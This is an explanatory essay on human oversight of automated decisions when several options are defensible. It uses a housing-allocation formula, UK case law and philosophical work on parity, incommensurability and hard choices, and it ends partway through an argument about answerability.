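# Human oversight of automated decisions where several options are defensible

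## Decisions with more than one defensible answer

Human oversight of automated decisions means any arrangement that lets a person examine, change, stop or replace a decision that software makes about people. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers use such software to rank applicants, assess claims and flag risks, and regulators often rely on a human reviewer to catch its mistakes. Some decisions, however, have no single correct answer. A defensible option is one that a competent, well-informed and fair decision-maker could choose and justify, even if another such person with the same file would choose differently. An open choice is a decision with at least two defensible options, where the facts, the rules and agreed values don't single one out. The software still has to return one result, and the reviewer's purpose is much less clear than when the system has made an error.

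### One flat, three applicants

Suppose a housing office has one flat to let and three applicants for it. Staff score each applicant from 0 to 10 on need and from 0 to 10 on time spent waiting, and a program ranks them by this formula:

score = w × need + (1 − w) × waiting

The weight w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much need counts relative to waiting. At w = 1 only need counts, and at w = 0 only waiting counts.

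| Applicant | Need | Waiting | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With w at 0.6, A gets the flat by 6.6 to 6.2. With w at 0.4, B gets it by 6.8 to 5.4. The two scores are equal when 9w + 3(1 − w) = 5w + 8(1 − w). That simplifies to 3 + 6w = 8 − 3w, so w = 5/9, or about 0.56. With the same facts about both households, A leads above that value and B leads below it.

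C never comes first, because A and B both beat C on need and on waiting. A's lead over C is 1 + 4w and B's is 6 − 5w, and neither falls below 1 at any weight. People who disagree about the relative importance of need and waiting can therefore still agree that C should not get this flat.

The officials have no such agreement about A and B. One can point to the severity of A's need, another to how long B has put up with bad housing. Yet the program prints one ranking, in which A's place above B looks just like A's place above C. The margins don't help either, because they measure the gap between A and B under a chosen weight, not whether that weight was right. A beats B by four points at w = 1, and B beats A by five at w = 0.

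The choice between A and B is open only if defensible values of w lie on both sides of 5/9. If the council had agreed that w must be between 0.6 and 0.8, A would rank above B at every weight in that range, and the council would not need to settle the exact weight to choose between them.

### What the law rules out and what it leaves open

Real housing schemes differ on this question. Some English councils group applicants into broad bands. Others award points for categories of need and, as the housing charity Shelter explains in *Local authority allocation schemes*, often add points for time on the list. The scheme run by the Northern Ireland Housing Executive, the region's public housing authority, leans towards A. It awards up to 40 points for primary social needs and up to another 40 for other social needs, but no more than 10 for waiting. Applicants earn 2 waiting points a year, and only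 if they have been on the list for over two years and have other points.

The London borough of Newham leaned towards B, and its scheme led to a test case in the House of Lords, *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009). Newham put applicants in any of five statutory categories of need, such as homelessness, overcrowding or medical grounds, into a single band. When several of them bid for the same property, it went to whoever had been in the band longest. The council dealt separately with a few narrowly defined groups in extreme need. Counsel for Mr Ahmad argued that ranking by date took no account of how badly each household needed to move, and two lower courts found the scheme unlawful. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reversed them. Lord Neuberger accepted that the system was "rough and ready", but he also considered it clear, cheap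 to run and transparent, and thought finer bands would rest more on value judgements. Parliament had required a "reasonable preference" for the listed groups and left the scheme's other principles to the council.

The judges held that a rational council could adopt waiting time as a criterion, not that it was a better criterion than degree of need. Lady Hale also sketched some policies that might fall outside the range, but warned that nobody had tested her examples in argument: priority for small families over large ones, for outsiders over residents, or for those who had waited the shortest time over those who had waited the longest. The last of these policies would put applicant C ahead of A and B, so excluding C depends not only on arithmetic but also on an agreed value, that a long wait counts in an applicant's favour.

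An earlier case about schools made the same distinction in more general terms. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep five grammar schools that its predecessor had planned to abolish. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the old plan, on the ground that it was acting "unreasonably", but he lost in court. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976), Lord Diplock explained that conduct is unreasonable in public law only if no sensible authority would have decided on it, and that discretion involves "a right to choose between more than one possible course of action" where reasonable people may differ. The minister therefore could not overrule the council just because he strongly preferred the other course. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) similarly defines discretionary power as latitude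 to choose, from several legally admissible decisions, the one that the authority finds most appropriate. Organisations outside government also give their staff discretion, so in general discretion is authority, given by law or by an organisation, to choose among permitted options.

An option must be legal to be defensible, but legality is not enough. A council's own published priorities or good sense may rule out a policy that a court would let stand.

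### Open choices and unanswered questions of fact

An open choice is easy to confuse with a factual question that nobody can answer yet. The philosopher Atay Kozlovski separates the two: Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, sets questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, or which stock will bring the best return, against the question whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. Nobody knows today which stock will do best. There will be an answer all the same, and a better forecast would come closer to it. No forecast, however good, could tell a hospital whether to favour the worst off. (Philosophers discuss such pairs of options under the names incommensurability and parity.)

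A housing file contains questions of both kinds. Whether the damp in A's present home will make a child ill this winter and when B registered are both questions of fact. Such facts can change the ranking. If an inspector visits A and finds that the need score should have been 7, A scores 5.4 at w = 0.6 and falls behind B, and the crossing point moves from 5/9 to 5/7, or about 0.71. If the correct score is 4, B is ahead on both counts, so no weight puts A first and the choice is no longer open.

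So it is worth getting the facts right before arguing about weights. But if the scores really are 9 and 3 for A and 5 and 8 for B, checking them further will not show what w should be. A rough test is whether two officials who accepted every fact in the file would still disagree. If they would, more data will not resolve the disagreement.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because scoring also involves judgement. A need score of 9 depends partly on how the assessor compares overcrowding with illness, so two careful assessors might give A an 8 and a 9 without either misreading anything. In the Newham case, Lord Neuberger quoted Lady Hale's earlier remark that "need is a relative concept", one that trained social workers are better placed to assess than courts.

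### Settling one case or settling them all

The choice between A and B can be made at two levels. An officer can look at both files and give the flat to A or B, which is a case-level choice. Or the council can make a policy-level choice by fixing w in advance, which determines the outcome for this pair and every other pair on the list. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) point out in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that public bodies have discretion both in specifying policy goals and in deciding individual cases.

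An officer who sets the ranking aside to house A changes one letting, but a council that raises w from 0.4 to 0.6 for A's sake reverses the order of every pair whose crossing point lies between those values. Most of the people affected will never know why they moved. Lady Hale made the same point about judges. A court sees the claimant in front of it, but if it orders the council to give more weight to one factor, other factors must count for less, and the court cannot weigh the claims of the many people who are not there. Somebody has to look at the whole list when a policy changes. The Northern Ireland Housing Executive has published a study that does this, modelling how removing certain points would alter both applicants' ranking and the resulting allocations.

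Newham's scheme used the date rule for ordinary cases but let officers allocate housing in "special cases not covered by normal allocation rules", a provision that Lord Neuberger thought sensible. Lord Scott thought that if officials, however experienced, chose among applicants in the same band, the process would lack transparency and invite lawsuits over favouritism. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, sets out the case for discretion. A person can notice a relevant circumstance that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and can ask whether applying the rule would still serve its purpose. The Council of Europe asks authorities to apply general guidelines consistently and to take account of the particular circumstances of each case. These demands conflict, because an exception made for one applicant's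 circumstances will look inconsistent to another applicant.

### What the software returns and what the reviewer can do

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. It does not have to use machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts systems that follow predefined rules (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025), so the housing formula would qualify.

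If an officer makes the final decision after seeing the ranking, the software is a decision-support system. The EDPS distinguishes this from automated decision-making, but warns that a recommendation already reflects intermediate steps, such as which data count as relevant and what to infer from them. Where staff rely heavily on the output, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. An officer who receives a list with A at the top is in that position. The program applied w before the officer opened the file, and unless the list shows the weight, the officer may not realise that B was the other defensible answer.

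Other systems return a prediction rather than a decision. A model might estimate a 30 per cent chance that A's household will be homeless within a year. Even if that figure is accurate, somebody still has to decide how much that risk should count against B's long wait. Barocas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automation, and the balance between need and waiting is set differently in each. Programmers may code a rule that policymakers wrote, in which case w can be read from the rule. A model may imitate past officials and so reproduce roughly the balance they struck. Or a model may learn whichever weights best predict a chosen outcome, and much of the argument about values then shifts to which outcome to choose.

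Official accounts of human oversight focus on error. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes oversight as people supervising the system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them, particularly when a result is erroneous, biased or inappropriate. Barocas and colleagues give an example of such an error. An assessor using a system for deciding who should receive a state-funded caregiver recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. Any reviewer who knew the facts would correct this.

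A reviewer looking at A and B has no comparable error to correct. Whether the officer swaps them or leaves them alone, the decision doesn't show if the program was right or wrong. This makes some of the usual measures of oversight hard to interpret. The EDPS suggests that organisations track the error detection rate and how often staff override the system. Open choices contain no errors of this kind to detect, and a low override rate could mean that officers agree with the council's weight or that they have never thought about it. The EDPS also treats it as a sign of poor design when a system often needs human intervention to function correctly. That is sound advice about errors, but a system designed to hand open choices to a person might involve staff often even when it works as intended.

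The pair A and B raises three questions. Why should a person make this choice when a council can fix w in advance and a program can apply it identically to everyone? Where in a system has somebody already made the choice, perhaps without noticing, before any officer opens a file? How could an applicant, an auditor or a court check that the choice was made properly when there is no correct ranking to compare the result with?

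## How several options come to be defensible

Two officials can agree on every fact about applicants A and B and still disagree about who should get the flat. Perhaps neither household has the stronger claim, or one does but the officials can't tell which. Or perhaps the law lets the council choose either, regardless of whose claim is stronger. The explanation affects whether further enquiry could help, whether the council could fairly toss a coin, and what an officer can honestly tell the household that loses.

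### Neither better nor equal

If neither claim is stronger, it is natural to conclude that they are equally strong. The small-improvement argument shows why that can be a mistake. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa published an early version in 1974, and Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives it in roughly this form, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
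2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

Ruth Chang, the philosopher who has done most to develop the argument, illustrates it with desserts. A diner may find neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream may then make the pie tastier to the diner, but still not tastier than the sorbet. Every step of the argument has to use the same standard, here how good the dessert tastes to the diner. If step 2 were about taste and step 3 about health, the conclusion would not follow.

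The housing formula can't produce this pattern while w is a single number. At w = 5/9, A and B tie at about 6.33, so raising A's waiting score from 3 to 3.5 puts A ahead. But suppose the officials regard every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as defensible, and call one claim stronger only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Then neither A nor B has the stronger claim. A+, which is A with a waiting score of 3.5, has a stronger claim than A but not than B, because A+ scores 5.7 to B's 6.8 at w = 0.4 and 6.8 to B's 6.2 at w = 0.6. All three premises therefore hold. A's waiting score would have to rise above 5.33 for A to lead B across the whole range.

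That improvement is big, so "roughly equal" misdescribes such pairs. In an Oxford thesis on how judges reason, Grant (2014) argues that in law, too, even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct one.

Ordinary people may not accept all three steps. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5 per cent discount on one of the pair. Between 37 and 51 per cent still said that neither was better, as steps 1 and 3 require. But many of them rejected step 2, that the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. Only 6 of 21 people accepted it for drinks and 3 of 14 for events, against 17 of 29 for courses. When a separate group answered only the question about step 2, over 85 per cent called the discounted option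 better. So some people who seem to face a hard choice may just be ignoring a trivial discount. The argument works only if the chooser sees the change as an improvement, so a council would likewise have to decide whether half a point for waiting means anything.

### Ignorance, incomparability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers often call two options, A and B, incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang uses that word only for values with no common unit of measurement. Such values can still be compared. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but it is easy to say which contributes more to a good life. It is harder to explain why, in other cases, neither option is better even though they aren't equal.

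A sceptic can reject step 1 by arguing that one claim really is stronger, or that they are exactly equal, and the officials don't know which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with cases where ignorance seems unlikely. A person comparing coffee with tea normally has the last word on which tastes better to her. A hiring committee that has studied and debated two philosophers' complete work may have positive grounds for judging neither more talented, rather than merely lacking grounds to rank them. The committee is closer to the housing office, but it is the weaker example because nobody has the last word on talent or need. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, adds that choosers need only "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence for what is at stake. Someone can carry on to work if she is fairly sure that the kitchen lights are off, but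 she needs to be surer about a gas stove. By that standard, officials allocating a home would need a lot of confidence before they ruled out ignorance.

Joseph Raz accepted step 1 and concluded that such options are incomparable. As Constantinescu (2011) explains in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Raz meant that it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. Raz thought people could still choose rationally, because reasons make each option eligible and the will then selects one. On his view, someone offered a pear or a banana may take the pear because she wants it, even though her wanting it is not a reason in its favour. Chang objects in *Hard Choices* that if the wish was relevant, it belonged in the comparison from the start, and if it wasn't, bringing it in changes the question. Her objection is stronger when an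 officer allocates a flat than when someone chooses a piece of fruit, since nobody thinks the officer's wish to house A should decide who gets the flat.

Chang's own answer is parity, a fourth way in which options can compare when neither is better and they are not equal. Her 2002 argument for it starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If that holds at every step back up the series, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since none of the three usual relations (better, worse and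 equal) fits them, there must be a fourth.

She allows an exception where a rule forbids trading one criterion against another. Suppose the council agreed only that an applicant ranks higher if she does at least as well on both need and waiting time, and better on one. C would rank below both A and B. But A and B would be incomparable, because parity is possible only where officials may weigh need against waiting time, and here they may not.

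John Broome explains the pattern by vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009, first printed in 1997), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. He thinks there is no determinate answer, because it is indeterminate exactly how the relevant factors weigh against each other. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe the row of churches he uses to develop the idea. Those at one end are less impressive than Stonehenge, those at the other end are more impressive, and those in between fall in a "zone of indeterminacy".

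Broome argues that this rules out incomparability and parity. Suppose there were a middle stretch of churches for which it was false that the church was more impressive than Stonehenge, and also false that Stonehenge was more impressive. The edges of this stretch would presumably be blurred. Near the upper edge there would be churches for which "Stonehenge is more impressive" is false, while "the church is more impressive" is neither true nor false. But Broome holds that if the first statement is false and the second is not, the second must be true. The edge would then be sharp, which he finds implausible, so he rejects the middle stretch. Critics have offered counterexamples to his principle. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without it, while Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) builds a formal model that allows for both vagueness and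 incommensurability.

The small-improvement argument can't settle this dispute, as *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza 2008) points out. For example, two officials can do the same arithmetic with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 but interpret the range differently. One may think "stronger claim" is vague and take the range as a set of ways to make it precise. The other may think "stronger" is perfectly clear and take the range as the weights a fair person has to choose between.

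The explanation affects how an officer should describe the result. If A and B are incomparable or on a par, it is false that A has the stronger claim, even though housing A is permissible. If the matter is vague, it is neither true nor false that A's claim is stronger. If the officials don't know whose claim is stronger, A's may be. In each case, it is safer for the officer to tell B that the council chose to put severity of need first than to say that A's claim was stronger.

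### Tossing a coin

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of selecting something. People choose when they select an option for a reason that favours it over the others, and pick when they have no such reason and just take one. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of seemingly identical ones, and who needs no reason for taking the one on the left.

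If two housing applicants had identical files, an officer would have no reason to prefer either and could only pick one. A coin toss might be better because, as Reuter and Messerli note, unconscious bias can influence a pick. The case of A and B is different because there are good reasons for housing each of them, and those reasons differ.

Chang thinks tossing a coin would be wrong in this kind of case if the options are on a par. In *Hard Choices* she matches each relation between options with a response, and she calls a coin toss between options on a par "intrinsically irrational". People may pick between equal options, by coin if they like. Between incomparable options they can only "plump", which means selecting without any guidance from reason, so a coin is no worse than any other method. (Raz's view also seems to permit a coin toss, since reason rules out neither option.) If it is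 indeterminate what to do, Chang says it is always rational to settle the matter arbitrarily. If officials don't know which claim is stronger, the right response depends on whether they could find out. If they could, it would be too early to toss a coin, but if they never could, they might as well toss one.

Chang's 2002 argument doesn't establish this for a housing office. She imagines Jack, who has to sort statements into true and false with no deadline and nothing at stake. He may toss a coin over whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but not over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. That seems right, since a coin can't show who was more creative. But the officer has to let a flat, and can toss a coin without pretending that it shows whose claim is stronger. In her footnotes, Chang exempts cases where someone must decide at once, and allows a chooser to switch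 to a different standard when the old one makes the choice difficult. She also concedes that people could argue in earnest about borderline baldness if their taxes depended on it, so the contrast between vagueness and parity weakens once a decision has consequences.

*Hard Choices* itself raises a further difficulty. Chang recommends that people facing options on a par commit to one of them, putting their will behind some feature of it and so giving themselves a new reason to choose it. (She later based a proposal for machines on this idea.) But she also thinks people can rationally "drift" into an option, for instance by entering law because it is the easiest path or will please their parents. If drifting is rational, it is hard to see why following a coin is irrational. Tossing a coin to end a deadlock doesn't by itself express any view about how the options compare, so it need not treat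 them as equal when they aren't.

Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people the question, again using drinks, events and courses of study. They classed a choice as hard if a 5 per cent discount didn't settle it, and compared people whose choice was hard with people whose choice wasn't.

| Choice between | Accept a coin when a discount settles it | Accept a coin when the choice is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
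| Two events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Two courses of study | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across the three scenarios, 65 per cent of participants accepted a coin toss in the easier cases and 58 per cent in the hard ones, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Raising the stakes had a clearer effect. About 75 per cent accepted a coin toss to decide which of two countries to live in for a year, but only 50 per cent did for a stay of 25 years. One person who rejected a coin toss for choosing courses said that a major decision can't be left to chance.

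Survey answers can't refute a claim about what is rational, and the respondents were choosing for themselves, not for two families. Still, neither Chang's argument nor the data supports the view that parity alone rules out tossing a coin. The stakes seem to explain people's reluctance better than parity does, and the stakes for A and B are the same however their claims compare. An objection to tossing a coin for the flat would have to rest on what the council owes the two households, such as a reason they can examine. Whether a public lottery could meet that duty is a question of procedure.

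### Reasonable disagreement

A choice can also be open because the people entitled to a say in it disagree, even if each of them finds it easy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "burdens of judgement" for the reasons why sincere, competent people reach different conclusions even after full and free discussion. He listed six:

- The evidence is complex and conflicting.
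- People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague, so hard cases call for interpretation.
- Each person's experience of life affects how they assess evidence and weigh values.
- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides of a question.
- No set of institutions can make room for every value, so people have to select among them.

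Several of these apply to A and B. The officials weigh need and waiting time differently, "need" is vague, and someone who grew up in overcrowded housing may well judge A's situation differently from someone who didn't.

Rawls didn't conclude that all the competing views were correct. Two good radiologists may reasonably disagree about a shadow on a scan until a biopsy shows that one was wrong. No comparable test exists for w, but that doesn't prove it has no correct value. If morality required councils always to house whoever suffers most, w would be 1 and the official who favours B would be mistaken, though she might still have reached her view carefully and in good faith.

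Disagreement among reasonable people shows that several answers are reasonable to hold. Showing that several are right takes a separate argument, such as the small-improvement argument. An option can be defensible without being right, so several options can be defensible even if a perfectly wise judge would see only one right answer.

However, much ordinary disagreement isn't reasonable. If one official skimmed A's file, or dislikes A's nationality, the two officials' disagreement isn't evidence that more than one option is defensible. Agreement doesn't prove that only one option is defensible, either. Officials who trained in the same office may all prioritise waiting time out of habit, and never hear a colleague make a respectable case for need.

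### When legal rules run out

Legal rules settle many cases that values would leave open, but lawyers dispute how far they go. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that any rule in general words has an "open texture", meaning that it is clear in standard cases and uncertain at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart attributed this uncertainty to lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of facts and to their not having settled their aims for cases they didn't foresee. Until the toy car appears, nobody has decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's enjoyment. Hart thought that existing law does not dictate an answer in such a case, and that the judge has discretion to choose one.

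Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Model of Rules* (1967) and *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that law contains principles as well as rules. He cited an American case from 1889, *Riggs v Palmer*, in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that when rules give no clear answer, judges must look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole. He imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could do this completely. In Dworkin's view, there is almost always a right answer about the parties' legal rights, even if competent lawyers disagree about it and nobody can prove it.

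Hart's account easily explains why the law leaves some choices open, but those choices still exist if Dworkin is correct. The right answer to a legal question may be that the official has a choice. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, could agree with the House of Lords that Newham was free to rank housing applicants by date, and still have no legal ground for preferring need to waiting time.

Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion" using the example of a sergeant. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the order sets a standard, but applying it takes judgement. If the lieutenant says to take any five, the order sets no standard for choosing among them. In the third sense, the sergeant has discretion if nobody may overrule the selection. The sergeant can have this final say even though there is a truth about who is most experienced. In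 the same way, an official can have authority to settle a question that has a right answer, because somebody must act before everyone agrees. The minister in *Tameside* may have been right about grammar schools, but he had no power to impose his view on a council that was acting reasonably.

Law can also settle a choice that values leave open. Grant argues that where values are incommensurable, judges can reasonably decide in more than one way, but that the authority of law can sometimes give them a conclusive reason for one decision. Newham's date rule gave its officers such a reason in ordinary cases. Once the council adopted the rule, B came before A, although the council had learned nothing new about which household deserved the flat more.

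### Whether more data could close the choice

A system designed to maximise a score can make these problems look like a shortage of information. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, observes that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is calculation. This holds for the housing formula once somebody has fixed w, and better data then gives a better ranking. But the theory takes the aim as given, so it can't be used to decide whether w should be 0.4 or 0.6.

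New facts, such as a corrected need score for A, can still change the options. A survey might find that 70 per cent of residents would put need first, but that settles the weight only if the council has already decided to follow the residents' view.

The table assumes that the basic facts about A and B are already correct.

| Why the choice is open | Could more data close it? | What else could close it |
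|---|---|---|
| One option is better, but nobody knows which | Only if the doubt depends partly on undiscovered facts | Better argument about values |
| The options are exactly equal | Yes, if it reveals any relevant difference | Picking, or a coin |
| The options are incomparable | No, unless new facts change the options themselves | A decision that reason permits but does not require |
| The options are on a par | No, unless new facts make one clearly better | A commitment to one of the values at stake |
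| "Better" is vague | No, unless new facts take the case out of the borderline zone | A decision about where to draw the line |
| Reasonable people weigh the values differently | In part, by removing disagreement about facts | Persuasion, compromise or a vote |
| Legal rules run out, as Hart thought | No, though facts can show which rule applies | A ruling, a new rule or an official's use of discretion |
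| The law has a right answer that is hard to find, as Dworkin thought | Rarely | Legal argument, or a decision by whoever has the final say |

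## Why a person is thought to be needed

If nothing in the file shows whether A or B should have the flat, the council can still decide without asking an officer. It can fix w at 0.6 and let the program house A, or have the program draw lots. The claim that a person should make an open choice therefore needs a further argument. The main arguments appeal to commitment, answerability, authority, attention to the individual and reciprocity. Some of them would require an officer to consider A and B, while others would require only that councillors had chosen the weight.

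### Committing when the reasons run out

Ruth Chang's argument starts from her idea of parity:

1. When options are on a par, the facts and values at stake don't favour either.
2. A person can still commit to one of them, and the commitment gives that person a new reason to choose it.
3. Machines can't make commitments on people's behalf.
4. Nothing about how such options compare ever makes it permissible to select one at random.
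5. So a machine that makes decisions for people should recognise these choices and hand them over.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang denies that machines have this power. Her chapter *Human in the Loop!* rejects random selection. The chapter doesn't call for a ban on automated decisions. She writes that algorithms already determine who qualifies for a mortgage and that people will keep building machines that choose for them. People are also already "in the loop", for instance when they launch an autonomous weapon, cancel a machine's decision or supply the weights for a formula. Chang wants to bring them in at a different point, when the options are on a par.

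Ruth Chang calls her design the Parity Model, or more broadly the Parity Framework. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she objects that current systems always treat one option as better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. She would add a fourth output, in which the system defers to a person. In the recruitment example in *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the system alerts the hiring committee when it meets a hard choice. The committee works out which values matter most for the post, and its answer affects both the appointment and how the algorithm treats later candidates. The work is at an early stage and includes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models and a prototype app in which a language model helps people with personal choices.

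In the housing office, such a system would put C last without consulting anyone and send A and B to a panel. If the panel committed itself to severity of need, the program would raise w above 5/9. A would get the flat, and later pairs of applicants would change places too. The panel would have set policy for the whole list while looking at only two files. Lady Hale warned courts against doing this in the Newham case.

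Commitment is easier to understand when people choose for themselves. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of a woman who, by committing to Harry, makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. It's much less clear that an officer's commitment to need gives B any reason to accept losing the flat. The officer acts for the council, so if a commitment matters here, it should be the council's. Councillors can make it once, by debating and adopting the weight. Chang might reply that they won't know what they stand for until they see real cases like A and B. That is a good reason to show them such cases before they vote, and to let them revisit the weight, but not to have a person settle every pair.

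### Whether software can recognise an open choice

Chang's proposal needs software that can distinguish open choices from easy ones, but Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning can't represent options on a par. A learning system needs an objective function, a formula that gives each result a single number so that results can be compared. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, whereas options on a par are neither better or worse than each other nor equal. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) add that parity, unlike equality, isn't transitive. A may be on a par with B, and B with A+, a slightly improved A, even though A+ is better than A, so no single ranked list can show all three relations.

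Goodman also doubts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a system could learn people's values by watching what they do. Someone facing a hard choice may have no preference until she chooses, so the system would have nothing to discover beforehand.

Goodman's main example is a hiring program that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive requirements conflict in all but special cases. The requirements are that a given score means the same chance of being suitable for a man as for a woman, that suitable men and suitable women have the same average score, and that unsuitable men and unsuitable women also have the same average score. Goodman concludes that rival definitions of fairness are on a par, and that people must commit to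 one. The conflict alone doesn't prove that the definitions are on a par, since one might be better for hiring. Goodman also accepts that a system can apply the definition once people have committed to it. So even if he is right, his example calls for a person when the employer sets up the program, not for every applicant.

Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that systems built to optimise face two problems. They can't tell when options are incommensurable (the Identification Problem), and even if they could, they could only pick one arbitrarily (the Resolution Problem).

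The two usual ways of handling several objectives show why identification fails. Engineers can combine the objectives into a weighted sum, as the housing formula does, but that always yields a ranking or a tie. They can also have the system discard any option that another at least matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front. Here it would drop C and keep A and B, which looks promising.

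Another applicant, D, scores 9 for waiting but 0 for need. D is on the front because nobody has waited longer. Yet B outscores D by 6.8 to 5.4 at w = 0.4 and by 6.2 to 3.6 at w = 0.6, so officials will all put B ahead of D whichever weight in that range they use. The front doesn't distinguish this easy choice between B and D from the open one between A and B. In Wang's starker example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on a Pareto front. A front also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones.

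As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a set of weighted formulas that run side by side, each with different acceptable weights. If they all agree, the system has a preference, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. The housing office could run the formula at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. Both versions put B above D and put C last, but they disagree about A and B, and still do when A's waiting score rises from 3 to 3.5, as the small-improvement argument requires. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept, not a tested technology, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single formula, though the cost would be trivial for a formula this simple.

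Somebody still has to choose the ensemble's weights. With w = 0.6 and w = 0.8, the two versions would agree on A, so the program would not flag the pair. The program can detect an open choice only after people have decided which weights are defensible.

The Resolution Problem depends on Wang's demanding definition, under which an agent resolves a hard choice only if deliberation takes it from having no preference to having one. People do this by reconsidering their aims. Wang knows of no technology that lets a system revise its objectives in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own rewards do so within a framework that people designed. A random draw would select an option without resolving the choice in this sense. Wang isn't sure that anyone should build a system that could resolve hard choices, since it might adopt aims that people don't share. But a housing office may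 not need this kind of resolution, because nobody has to form a preference between A and B if a public lottery would treat them fairly.

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current systems miss hard choices, but criticises their reasoning on four counts:

- They don't say which kinds of AI they mean, and they ignore large language models.
- They don't explain why software has to recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on simpler programs that can't.
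- They apply a theory about responding to reasons to systems that, in Wang's view, don't respond to reasons at all.
- They offer no constructive proposal.

The last complaint doesn't fit the Parity Model, which is an attempt to build such software. The point about older programs is more serious. Wang answers that newer systems take on more general tasks with less supervision, so the same limitation matters more. Wang also points out that handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of some systems. A self-driving car, for example, would be dangerous if it kept returning control to its driver.

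Large language models complicate this debate because they can already describe a choice as hard and explain what favours each side. Wang accepts this but argues that a model predicting text isn't itself weighing the options. Wang also finds that existing studies of models' decisions don't test the right thing. Some assume that a model always either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others examine how a model responds when principles conflict, but principles also conflict in easy choices such as B against D. A 50–50 split between a model's answers isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice either, since it could equally mean that the options are equal or that information is missing.

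This leaves open whether, and how reliably, language models can recognise hard choices. Wang thinks a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but doubts that anyone could collect good enough data, because few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference. A housing office needs only a flag that appears when defensible weightings rank the options differently, whether or not the model itself finds the choice hard. Staff could test for this by giving the model pairs they had already classified, varying the order and wording, and checking whether it flags A against B, and A+ against B, but not B against D.

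### Someone to answer for the choice

B's household may want to hear from somebody why it lost. The argument from answerability treats this as a condition of a proper decision:

1. People who lose out in a serious decision have a claim to reasons from someone who takes responsibility for it.
2. In an open choice, the facts and rules don't supply the reason that tipped the balance, so it has to come from whoever chose.
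3. Software can't take responsibility for a choice.
4. So a person has to make it.

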